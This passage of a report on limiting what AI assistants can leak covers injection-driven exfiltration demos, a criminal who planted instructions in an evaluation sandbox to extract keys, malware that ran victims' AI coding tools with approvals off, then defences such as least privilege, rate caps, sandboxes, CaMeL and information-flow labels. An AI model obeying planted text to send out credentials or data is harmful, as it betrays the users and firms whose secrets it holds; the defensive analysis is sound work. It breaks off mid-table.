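Microsoft's own record of SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dates from 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published. Microsoft reports no exploitation and says that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that customers need to take no action. It labels SearchLeak critical but scores it only 6.5, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak, partly because the victim had to click a link. That requirement gives an organisation with 2,000 staff only modest protection, because an attacker can send the link to all of them and needs only one to follow it.

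Willison's collection describes similar leaks in other products. Researchers demonstrated all of the following, and the dates are those of Willison's posts.

| Product | Data that could leave | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notion's AI agents, September 2025 | A client list with revenue figures | The web search tool accepted addresses as well as search terms |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Email addresses of sales leads | The list of approved sites still included a lapsed domain |
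| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Code and cloud credentials | The browser's approved list included a site where anyone could collect data |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Files the agent could see | The approved list included a service on which attackers could also hold accounts |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Links for downloading stored files | The agent could message its own user without approval, and those messages could load outside pictures |
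| Claude chat, July 2026 | The user's name, home city and employer | The limits on which pages the web tool could open |

In four of these products, the list of approved sites or the rule about permitted addresses allowed more than its authors realised. The Salesforce list was presumably safe when written, but became unsafe when the company let a listed domain lapse. An organisation can't assume that a list it checked at installation is still safe a year later.

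### Keys taken from an evaluation system

Criminals have also used planted text to steal. Anthropic attributes one such theft to GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms for money. GTG-50020 got malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests. The instructions caused it to output the credentials it held, including the vendor's production keys for several AI providers.

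A sandbox is meant to limit the damage that untrusted material can do to other systems. This one held valuable keys, so the material could reach them without escaping. The vendor had in effect created all three of Willison's conditions in a system that probably nobody had listed as an AI assistant.

GTG-50020 switched to using the stolen keys for its attacks on the vendor and on unrelated targets. From the same infrastructure, it then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful method with small changes for each. Anthropic does not say how many of the 30 lost anything. The actor also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

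Anthropic also saw several other actors use prompt injection to steal production keys from services built on LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to many providers' models. Thieves can sell such keys or use them to run their own AI work at the victim's expense, and the provider will attribute that work to the victim, at least at first. Anthropic is the only source for these thefts. It says the keys came from customers' systems and never from its own, and it has an interest in saying so. But its account describes confirmed misuse of customers' keys, which is stronger evidence of harm than a researcher's demonstration.

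### Malicious software that uses the victim's AI tools

Programmers use Nx, a popular set of tools downloaded from the npm registry, to build JavaScript programs. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published altered versions of Nx on npm. When a programmer installed one, a script collected credentials from the machine and checked for command-line AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it prompted the tool to list files likely to contain keys or cryptocurrency wallets.

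The script started these tools with their approval prompts turned off, so the programmer had no chance to refuse. To the operating system, this was a program that the programmer had installed, reading files that the programmer was allowed to read.

The script then uploaded what it had found to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts, which made the theft easy to confirm and let anyone copy the data. GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed credentials, counted 2,349 distinct secrets. The count does not separate what the AI tools found from what the script collected by ordinary means, so the AI's contribution can't be determined from it. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages the following month, searched for secrets with a conventional scanning program.

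Since then, thieves have become more interested in stealing access to AI. Anthropic describes criminals who set up websites offering discounted models and persuaded visitors to install fake copies of tools such as Claude Code. The fakes gathered every credential and login session on the machine, and kept sending the criminals new ones after the victim reset the old ones. In the ShinyHunters intrusions, attackers used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. GTG-50029 ran its month-long campaign against European political groups entirely on stolen keys.

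The Nx attacker used an AI tool to find credentials, but in these later cases the thief is often looking for AI credentials themselves, and a programmer's laptop may hold several. Anthropic advises organisations to guard AI keys as carefully as any other production credential.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it. One of Binance's internal AI tools played a part, but accounts differ on how much it mattered.

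Greig (2026) reports Binance's account in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. In June, an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance caught it and replaced the machine, but the attackers had already learned about the development team. By September they had reached another engineer through a fake job interview, which included an assignment containing malicious code that Binance's security software missed.

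By 20 October the attackers were moving from that engineer's machine to two others, and by 29 October they were inside the tools that control the exchange's wallets. They used stolen employee credentials to start the transfers. Other platforms helped Binance freeze about $2.85 billion.

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of five techniques, alongside the fake interviews and the malicious downloads. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) places it at the stage where the attackers reached the wallet engineers' devices. "Compromised" could mean that the attackers altered the tool, redirected it with planted text or used it through the first engineer's login, and each would require a different defence.

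Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element. He said the other steps, including the reuse of credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, were conventional and didn't need a model. He still considers the case important as the first large incident in which the public record mentions an attacker using the victim's own AI. Cybore sells a product for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so a theft that began with a fake interview suits its marketing, but Segal's list of steps largely matches Binance's.

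The headline on the same interview says that hackers turned Binance's AI "into a weapon", which goes further than the evidence. The theft is certain, and the victim itself reported the tool's involvement, but the tool helped with one stage of lateral movement, and nobody has reported that it moved money or carried data out. It is also unknown whether the attackers could have reached those two machines without the tool. They had been inside the company for weeks and had other methods, so they might well have managed it more slowly.

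### Files shared too widely

An assistant can also reveal confidential data without being attacked. Copilot searches with the permissions of whoever is using it, so it can find anything that person is allowed to open. Suppose someone in the example firm's personnel department saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all 2,000 staff. For years nobody else knew it was there. A warehouse worker who asks the assistant what managers earn may now get an answer and a link to the file.

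The assistant correctly applied the folder's permissions, but those permissions were wrong before the firm bought the assistant. Until then, the file had been hard to find, and the firm had unknowingly relied on that. Stopping planted text or blocking outside links would not help here.

The same folder is open to anyone who steals an employee's login. Suppose each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. A file that five people can open then has about a 0.5% chance of being accessible to a thief that year. For a file that all 2,000 can open, the chance is about 86%. The assistant leaves those odds unchanged, but it lets the thief find the file without guessing its name or location.

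Most measurements of the problem come from companies that sell tools for correcting such permissions. Varonis reported in its 2025 State of Data Security Report that 99% of the 1,000 organisations it studied had sensitive data exposed to AI tools. Varonis benefits when this figure is high, and the figure measures exposure, not theft. It also counts organisations rather than files, so a firm with one badly shared folder could count the same as a firm with thousands. The example firm would learn more by counting how many of its own sensitive files every employee can open.

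## Limiting what an AI system can list and read

An assistant can leak only the data it can reach, so the example firm restricts its access. This limits the damage from a planted email or a stolen login, without the firm having to predict which will come first. The firm follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its present task needs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

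OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, uses the term "excessive agency" for an AI system with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. This risk ranked sixth in OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models and, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, third in the 2026 list. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, wants security teams to assume that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and to set enforceable controls on what it can access.

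The firm can limit an AI system's access in four steps. It lists every connection the system has, works out what each one lets it reach, removes any access the task does not need, and uses controls outside the model to enforce limits on the rest.

### From inventory to enforcement

The inventory covers every link between an AI system and the firm's data, and the credential behind each link. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that interim NCSC advice from August 2026 includes keys for calling other software, permissions users have granted in a browser, keys for logging in to remote machines, and open sessions. Scheduled jobs, programmers' coding agents and test systems belong in the inventory too. GTG-50020 stole an AI vendor's production keys from an evaluation sandbox, a type of system that a list of "assistants" would probably have left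 out.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies, recommends a registry of approved agents. The organisation should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not listed. Refusing access stops forgotten connections from working, so their owners have to come forward.

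For each connection, the firm then records what the assistant can list, read and change. It should test this with the assistant's own credential, because the permissions someone granted it years ago may not match the product's description. For the support department, the result might look like this.

| Connection | Can list | Can read | Can change | What a support case needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
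| Customer database | All 500,000 customers | Every field | Contact details | One customer's contact details and orders |
| Support mailbox | All messages | All messages | Send and delete | One thread, and a draft reply |
| File store | Every folder open to all staff | Every file in them | Create, edit and delete | Product manuals |

Much of the excess comes from tools that do more than the buyer wanted. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool bought to summarise mail that can also send it. The firm could choose a tool that only reads mail, connect it with read-only permission, or make the user press "send" on every message. The first two options remove the tool's ability to send mail, while the third depends on the user noticing something wrong. OWASP also warns about tools that developers tried and abandoned but never disconnected.

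The firm cannot apply every limit by removing a tool, because the assistant needs to open some customer records but not others. Instructing the model to open only assigned cases is not enough, since planted text may override the instruction and the model may make a mistake. The database, or a program in front of it, has to check each request against the list of assigned cases and refuse requests for any others.

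The organisation must check an agent's permissions on every request. In one of the six agencies' invented scenarios, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up account details, but the organisation checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent keeps using its old approvals, and the attacker reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

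A support worker at the example firm handles 40 cases a day, each about one customer. If the assistant can open only those 40 records instead of all 500,000, the number exposed through that worker's account falls by a factor of 12,500. This reduction depends on access ending when a case closes. If access never ended, a worker who dealt with 40 different customers on each of 250 working days could open 10,000 records after a year, only 50 times fewer than the full set. The reduction also depends on who assigns the cases, because an assistant that can open a case for any customer can give itself access to any record.

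### Whose permissions the assistant uses

The assistant must present an identity when it queries the database. The firm can give it a shared service account, let it act with the permissions of whoever is using it, or issue a credential for one task. If support workers' own logins open every customer record, because any customer might call, an assistant acting with their permissions could also read every record.

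| Identity | Records a misdirected assistant could open | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | All 500,000, whoever is using it | One credential to manage; scheduled jobs work | Logs show only the shared account; revoking the credential stops everyone's assistant |
| User's own permissions | All 500,000 for a support worker, none for a warehouse worker | Existing access rules apply | Every system must recognise every user; overshared folders stay open |
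| Credential for one task | One, the customer on the case | The smallest loss | The firm must build and guard a service that issues credentials; unforeseen tasks fail until someone extends access |

Giving the AI system one shared account is the easiest setup, but it creates the confused deputy problem Hardy described, in which a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. OWASP recommends that the system act in the user's own context, with the minimum privileges. This stops the warehouse worker from using the system to read files that the worker's own account can't open. It does little about text planted in a support worker's mail, because the support worker's own permissions are already broad.

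A task credential also deals with that case. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. The assistant could open only a customer's own record while handling that customer's email, and no records while handling a stranger's.

Whichever option the firm chooses, each agent needs its own identity, as the NCSC also recommends. Logs can then record that the assistant made a query on behalf of a named employee. If the assistant uses the employee's login, an investigator cannot tell whether the employee or the assistant opened a record.

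A credential needs narrow permissions as well as a short life. A thief who could copy the firm's whole customer database in nine minutes would finish before a 15-minute token expired. If a thief can renew the token, as attackers did in some of Anthropic's 2026 cases, the original expiry time gives little protection.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) helps with parts of this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to check that each token was issued for that server, so a thief cannot use a calendar token on the customer database. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens and forbids a server from passing a token it has received to another service. The server must obtain a separate token for that service.

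But authorisation was optional in the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and remained so in July 2026. The specification also doesn't cover how an MCP server proves its identity to the databases and services it relies on, as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) notes. The example firm could follow every MCP rule between the assistant and the server, and still have the server log in to the customer database as an administrator.

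Permissions under MCP also tend to grow. A token carries "scopes", which are labels for permissions such as reading files. The client application should request only the scopes it needs, but if the server does not specify them, the client requests every scope the server advertises. When a later request needs more, the client asks for a new token covering both the old scopes and the new ones. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need extra privileges along the way. At the example firm, the client may start the morning with a token for orders and by evening hold one that also covers invoices and shared files. To limit this, the firm's authorisation server can issue fewer scopes than the client requests, and the firm can start each case without the scopes added in earlier ones.

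Scopes are also too coarse to enforce the case limit, because a scope that permits reading customer records normally covers all of them. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without further server checks as a common mistake.

Standards for agents' identities are still unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the draft, NIST asks industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk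 planned for November on NIST's next steps. A firm that builds its own system for task credentials now may have to rework it later.

### Permission to list

Listing a folder shows which files exist, and a file name such as "Leeds office closure" can reveal sensitive information even if the user can't open the file. A search tool can reveal just as much if it refuses to open a document but still reports that one matched the query. The safest approach is to return the same reply whether a record doesn't exist or the user isn't allowed to see it.

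A thief can also use a list to choose which records to take. Suppose 5,000 of the firm's customers, one in a hundred, are wealthy enough to interest a fraudster. A thief who can read 200 records a day but cannot tell which customers these are will find about two of them a day. With the same permission to read, a thief who can first list customers by annual spending can take all 5,000 in 25 days.

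Lists such as the ones GTG-1002 kept remain useful after the intruder loses access, because a firm can quickly change a stolen password but will not rename its servers or reorganise its databases after every incident.

The MCP security guidance recommends starting with a small set of permissions that contains only "low-risk discovery/read operations". This is sensible if "discovery" means finding out which tools are available. But discovery is not always low-risk, because an intruder wants a complete list of servers or customers at the start. The firm should require a separate permission for any function that lists people, machines or files.

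Many tasks don't need such a function. Willison's small database server could run any read-only query, which suits someone exploring his own blog. The support assistant could instead have a tool that opens the customer record for the current case. For callers without a case, a second tool could require an exact surname and postcode, reject blank or wildcard searches, and return at most three matches. OWASP likewise recommends narrow tools over open-ended ones such as a command line.

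Removing the list function does not help much if the record numbers are easy to guess. When customers are numbered from 1 to 500,000, a program can try each number in order. Random nine-digit numbers are better, but with half a million valid ones, one guess in 2,000 would still succeed. The firm needs much longer random numbers, and it must still check permission when someone presents a correct one. Under a similar rule in MCP, having the reference number that a server uses to track work in progress does not prove who is asking.

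### Caps and bulk exports

An assistant with a good reason to open many records rarely needs all of them in one day. The firm could cap each account at 200 customer records a day, five times what a support worker needs. The database should count distinct records rather than requests, because one request may return 1,000 rows.

A thief would need 2,500 days to copy all 500,000 records with one stolen account, or 62.5 days with 40. If planted text reached the assistants of all 2,000 staff, and each account could read customer records, the assistants could copy the database in 1.25 days without any account exceeding its cap.

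The firm therefore needs a total cap as well. Suppose it has 100 support workers, who open about 4,000 records a day between them. A total cap of 5,000 records a day would make a full copy take at least 100 days, however many accounts the thief controlled. A thief who stayed within the 1,000 records a day that staff leave unused under the cap could take 49,000, about a tenth of the database, in seven weeks, roughly the length of the Mexican operation. A thief who took more would use up the day's allowance and stop the support desk from working, which staff would notice quickly. The main drawback of a total cap is that an attacker can use a handful of accounts to halt the desk on purpose.

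OWASP lists rate limits among measures that reduce damage but do not prevent it. Rate limits slow down reading, which gives alarms for unusual activity more time to work. However, they count all records equally, even though 200 well-chosen records may be worth more to a thief than 10,000 taken at random.

Some work needs thousands of records, such as sending 30,000 customers a letter about new prices. The firm can handle this with a separate export tool that requires a second person's approval. The approval screen should show how many records the query will return, which fields it includes and where the file will go. Ordinary software should take these facts from the query itself, since a summary by the model could be wrong or reflect planted instructions. Each approval should allow that query to run only once. The file can then go straight to the mailing system, so the model never handles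 the records.

The six agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker who misdirects the agent could also cause it to classify an export as routine.

### Keys and isolated execution

A model can use a key without seeing it, because the software that runs the tool call can add the key when it sends the request. If the key appears in the prompt, in a file the model reads or in an error message, the model can repeat it in an answer or pass it to another tool. A leaked key is worse than a leaked customer record, because a thief can use the key without the assistant and bypass any limits that only the assistant's software enforces. OWASP (2025) cites leaked credentials as a reason agents have operated far beyond their intended scope.

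MCP servers that run on the user's own computer should take their credentials from the "environment", the settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts. This keeps the credentials out of the protocol's messages. But a coding agent that can run commands on the same machine under the same account may also be able to read those settings. The credentials are safer if the program that holds them runs under a separate account or on a separate machine, where the agent can use it to make requests but cannot inspect it.

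Isolated execution extends these limits to the rest of the computer by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted area with only the files, programs and connections its task needs. A programmer's agent might get a copy of one project, with no access to the programmer's mail, saved passwords or other work. MCP's guidance recommends a sandbox for local servers, which otherwise run with the same privileges as the application that starts them. The six agencies also want agents to have no write access to logs, so that a misdirected agent cannot erase the record of its actions.

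The right level of isolation depends on what the agent handles. DIGIT describes an NCSC scale that runs from no isolation, where the agent shares a machine with other work, to dedicated hardware. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox, and recommends several layers of protection and regular checks. It also advises blocking network connections by default.

A sandbox would not necessarily have stopped the altered Nx packages, because their script started the victim's AI tools itself, with approval prompts turned off. If the sandbox is optional, malware can start the tool without it. To prevent this, the firm would have to make the operating system enforce the sandbox every time the tool runs.

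### What permitted queries can reveal

A limit on individual records can fail even when the system enforces it perfectly. Suppose the firm's assistant is allowed to report total salaries for groups but never one person's pay. A manager asks for the total for a team of ten and gets £412,000. The manager then asks for the total without one member and gets £371,000, which shows that this person earns £41,000.

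Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. A database can refuse questions about small groups, but a minimum of five people would have allowed both of the manager's queries. It can also refuse questions about groups that include nearly everyone, since subtracting such a group's total from the whole payroll would reveal the combined pay of the few people left out.

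Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that even both rules together usually fail. Suppose the firm answers only for groups of between 10 and 1,990 of its 2,000 staff. Let C be one employee, T the 800 people at head office, and S the total salary of a group. Then:

S(C) = S(C or T) + S(C or not T) − S(T) − S(not T)

Added together, the first two totals count C twice and everyone else once. The last two together count everyone once, so subtracting them leaves C's salary. Each of the four groups contains between 800 and 1,201 people, so the database answers all four queries. The paper calls a group like T a "general tracker" and found that almost all databases have one, which is usually easy to find.

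With query auditing, the system checks before answering a query whether the new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal any person's value. Chin and Özsoyoğlu (1982) developed this approach for totals in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*. The system treats each answered query as an equation and refuses any query that would let someone solve for one person's value, as the manager's second question would have.

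Auditing has limits, however. Two colleagues can split the questions between them, so the system has to combine the histories of everyone who might share answers. It also cannot detect when nine people in the team have told each other what they earn. As the history grows, the system refuses more and more harmless questions.

*Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) shows that refusing to answer a question can reveal the information the refusal was meant to protect. Suppose a user already knows that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Cara is £90,000, and asks for the highest between Ann and Bob. If one of those two earns £90,000, the system can safely answer, because either of them might be the one. If neither does, answering would reveal that Cara earns it, so the system refuses, but the refusal reveals the same thing. The paper's remedy is to decide whether to refuse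 without looking at the true answer, which means refusing more often.

Differential privacy adds random noise to answers. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gave the idea its mathematical basis. In its usual form, a method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of possible results R:

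Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R]

The smaller ε is, the less any result can depend on whether a given person is in the data. For totals, the standard method adds noise in proportion to the most one person can contribute, divided by ε. If the firm counts salaries only up to £100,000 and sets ε to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about £141,000. That much noise makes the answer almost useless for the team of ten, whose true total is £412,000. For all 2,000 staff, with a payroll of perhaps £80 million, the typical error is under 0.2%.

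Each answer weakens the protection. In the basic accounting, the ε values of successive queries add up, so 20 queries at ε = 1 allow a ratio of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which is no useful guarantee. An agent can ask 20 questions in a few seconds. The firm would have to cap the total ε and stop answering once staff queries reached the cap.

Differential privacy also doesn't suit a support worker who needs a customer's exact address, because it adds noise to the answers. Case limits are a better fit for questions about individuals like this one, while differential privacy works for questions about large groups. For small teams, it may be best to publish a few fixed totals each year and refuse requests for any others.

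### Whether tight limits make assistants useless

David C repeats a rule under which a model's privileges fall to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. The Record reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out the example firm's support assistant, since even one customer's record is sensitive. If the firm used the assistant anyway, it would be accepting a risk that the agencies advise against, although it could make that risk much smaller.

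Limits on what an assistant can read hinder some tasks more than others. A support worker who answers one customer at a time loses little when the assistant can open only that customer's record. An analyst who wants to know which customers bought a faulty part, and whether any of them wrote to complain, needs to search all customers' records. A limit tied to a single case would block that search, so the firm would need to run it as a separate, approved job.

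Asking a person to approve each step is a poor substitute for narrow access. If each of the firm's 10,000 daily sessions made five tool calls, staff would see 50,000 requests a day. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take about 139 hours, the full working day of 17 people. Most staff would soon click "yes" without reading. If only bulk exports needed approval, and one session in 1,000 required one, staff would see ten requests a day and could examine each one.

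Research on phones supports this concern. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3% of those in an online survey could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. An assistant's requests differ from app permissions, but they would come far more often. MCP's guidance also warns that users may reject a connection because its list of permissions is too long.

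Firm limits can make an agent less tiresome to use. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The agent could work without asking inside the sandbox because there was less it could damage. Anthropic sells the product, and the figure measures prompts rather than completed work, but it suggests that restricting access can also save people's time.

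The example firm can measure how often the limit would interfere with work. For a month, it could let support workers open records outside their assigned cases if they gave a reason, and log each time they did. If the 100 workers did this 200 times a day, or twice each, a supervisor could review a sample of the reasons. If they did it 2,000 times a day, half as often as they opened records on their own cases, the firm would probably have set the limit in the wrong place.

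## Keeping outside text from directing the assistant

Narrow access limits what a misdirected assistant can reach, but it does not stop a stranger's email from misdirecting it. The example firm's support assistant has to read customers' mail, and any message could contain planted instructions. Defences range from a warning in the prompt, which the model may ignore, to ordinary software that blocks certain tool calls regardless of what the model has read.

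### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the command language many of them use. An attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as the name box on a web form. If the website's program pastes that text into a longer command, the database may run the attacker's part too. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. They write the command in advance with a gap for the name and send the name separately, so the database can never run the name as a command.

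In December 2025, David C of the NCSC argued that this remedy does not work for language models. A database engine handles commands and data differently, and parameterised queries keep the two separate. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV asking for approval. Nothing inside the model marks that sentence as material to assess rather than an instruction to follow.

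David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and warns that it could follow the same course as SQL injection, which became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches. This argument is about what happens inside a model. Software outside the model can still keep instructions and data apart, and David C recommends safeguards of that kind.

### Warnings, training and classifiers

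The simplest defences change only the prompt. A developer can put markers around outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions between them, or repeat the employee's request after each tool result.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods with a benchmark that later researchers have used widely. The benchmark simulates office, messaging, travel and banking services. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 security cases that each combine a task with a planted instruction. Software then inspects the simulated services to see whether the user's goal, the attacker's goal or both were achieved.

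The 2024 models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. With no added defence, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in nearly half of the security cases. Repeating the user's request worked reasonably well against the attack wording used in the test, but the researchers doubted it would work against an attacker who expected it. Several defences also improved performance on ordinary tasks, presumably because they emphasised the original request.

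Developers can also train a model to give the user's instructions priority over anything in a document. However, Nasr and colleagues defeated a combination of two such training methods every time, and 12 other defences with similar ease, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

Leading models nonetheless resist most prompt injection attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, participants had to make the agent do something harmful without its final answer revealing the attack. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers have kept running new rounds,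 the latest in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Tests that use a fixed set of attack wordings understate what an attacker can achieve by adapting to the defence.

Even the lowest of those rates would matter to the example firm. If each planted email had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sent 200 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

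Classifiers can miss an attack, as Microsoft's did with the EchoLeak email, and they can also block too much. In the AgentDojo tests, one classifier cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to about 8%, but it flagged so much harmless text that the agent completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks. David C is particularly wary of any product whose seller says it can "stop" prompt injection, and of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

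Kolluri and colleagues call all these defences probabilistic because the defences make an attack less likely to work but cannot rule it out. They are still worth having if the firm does not rely on them alone.

### Human confirmation and the Rule of Two

A person who reads the request can refuse a call that every automatic defence has missed, provided the screen shows what will really happen. Kolluri and colleagues warn that an attacker may try to influence the text on that screen. They suggest showing where each piece of data came from, using records the attacker cannot alter.

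Meta's Rule of Two calls for approval when an agent combines outside text, private data and the ability to change things or communicate externally. In Meta's example, a mail assistant could follow the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without access to private data, or having a person check drafts to untrusted recipients before they are sent.

The example firm's support desk can use only the third option, so the assistant would write drafts for support workers to check and send. The desk cannot limit the assistant to trusted senders because its customers are strangers, and the assistant could not answer them without customer data.

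Evoke Security (2025), a security firm, calls the rule a good starting point but "not enough". It says one permitted combination limits what the agent can do, while another relies on human approval and so "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta accepts part of this criticism. It says the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and that background jobs fit the rule poorly because nobody is there to approve anything. The rule also does not prevent planted text from putting false information in an answer.

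The rule is also coarse, because it applies to a whole session. Once the support assistant has read one outside email and one customer record, every message it sends needs supervision, even if the message contains nothing from the email or the record. A system that tracked each piece of data separately could ask for approval less often.

### Fixing the plan first

An agent can commit to part of its plan before it reads anything an outsider wrote. In the simplest version, which Debenedetti and colleagues call a tool filter, the model picks the tools it will need based on the user's request, and the software disables the rest. An assistant asked only to summarise mail then cannot send any. The filter reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo to 7.5%. But in 17% of the security cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The filter also fails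 when the choice of tools depends on the results of earlier tool calls.

Willison proposed a stricter separation in 2023, the "dual LLM" pattern. One model plans the work and can call tools but never sees outside text, which is read by a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The planner refers to the second model's results by name, like a variable, and ordinary software fills in the contents later. This restores something like the separation between command and data in a parameterised query, because the planner finishes writing the command before the software inserts the results.

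CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and a team from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from outside text, such as an email address, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it and stores the result as a variable.

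Fixing the program protects the order of the steps but not the values in them. Suppose the program reads a chat channel, finds Bob's email address and sends him the time of a meeting. Planted text cannot add a step, but it can supply a different address for Bob. A scan for malicious wording would miss the false address because it looks like any other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such defences, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from "influence, not content alone".

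CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The label stays with the value and with anything the program derives from it. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't grant access to data. Before each tool call, a small Python function called a policy checks the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy for the send tool could deny any call whose recipient address came from chat messages.

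CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long job may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension also checks the whole program before it starts. For instance, it can find that a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, and send the problem back to the planner to fix.

### How labels spread and block a call

Microsoft's FIDES applies information-flow control, a method from the 1970s for tracking where data came from and where it may go. It gives each value a two-part label (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). The integrity part marks the value as untrusted if an outsider could have written or altered it, and as trusted otherwise. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read it.

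When the system derives a value z from x and y, it combines their labels:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔, called "join", combines two labels by keeping the stricter value for trust and for who may read. The result is trusted only if both inputs are trusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. Suppose an outside email is untrusted, and the account manager and the sender may read it. A customer file is trusted, and only the firm's account team, which includes the manager, may read it. A summary of both is untrusted, and only the manager may read it.

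Nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's input led to which part of its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model read. If the planner read one outside email directly, everything it proposed afterwards would be untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing a value in a variable, instead of showing it to the planner, whenever seeing the value would make the planner's label stricter.

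Unlike CaMeL's planner, which writes the whole program at the start, FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time. It can open a variable, but its later calls then carry the stricter label. It can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to hold a planted instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

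Two policies account for most of the blocking. The trusted-action policy allows a call only if trusted data determined the choice of tool and the important arguments, such as a recipient. The permitted-flow policy allows data to go only to people who may already read it. Kolluri and colleagues apply the first policy to tools with lasting effects. A tool that sends data out must satisfy at least one policy.

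Suppose a customer's accountant sends the example firm's account manager a genuine email asking for the customer's file. The manager asks the assistant to summarise the email, and then to send the file to the address in it.

| Step | Value | Integrity | Who may read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager asks for a summary | The request | Trusted | Anyone | The planner calls the mail tool |
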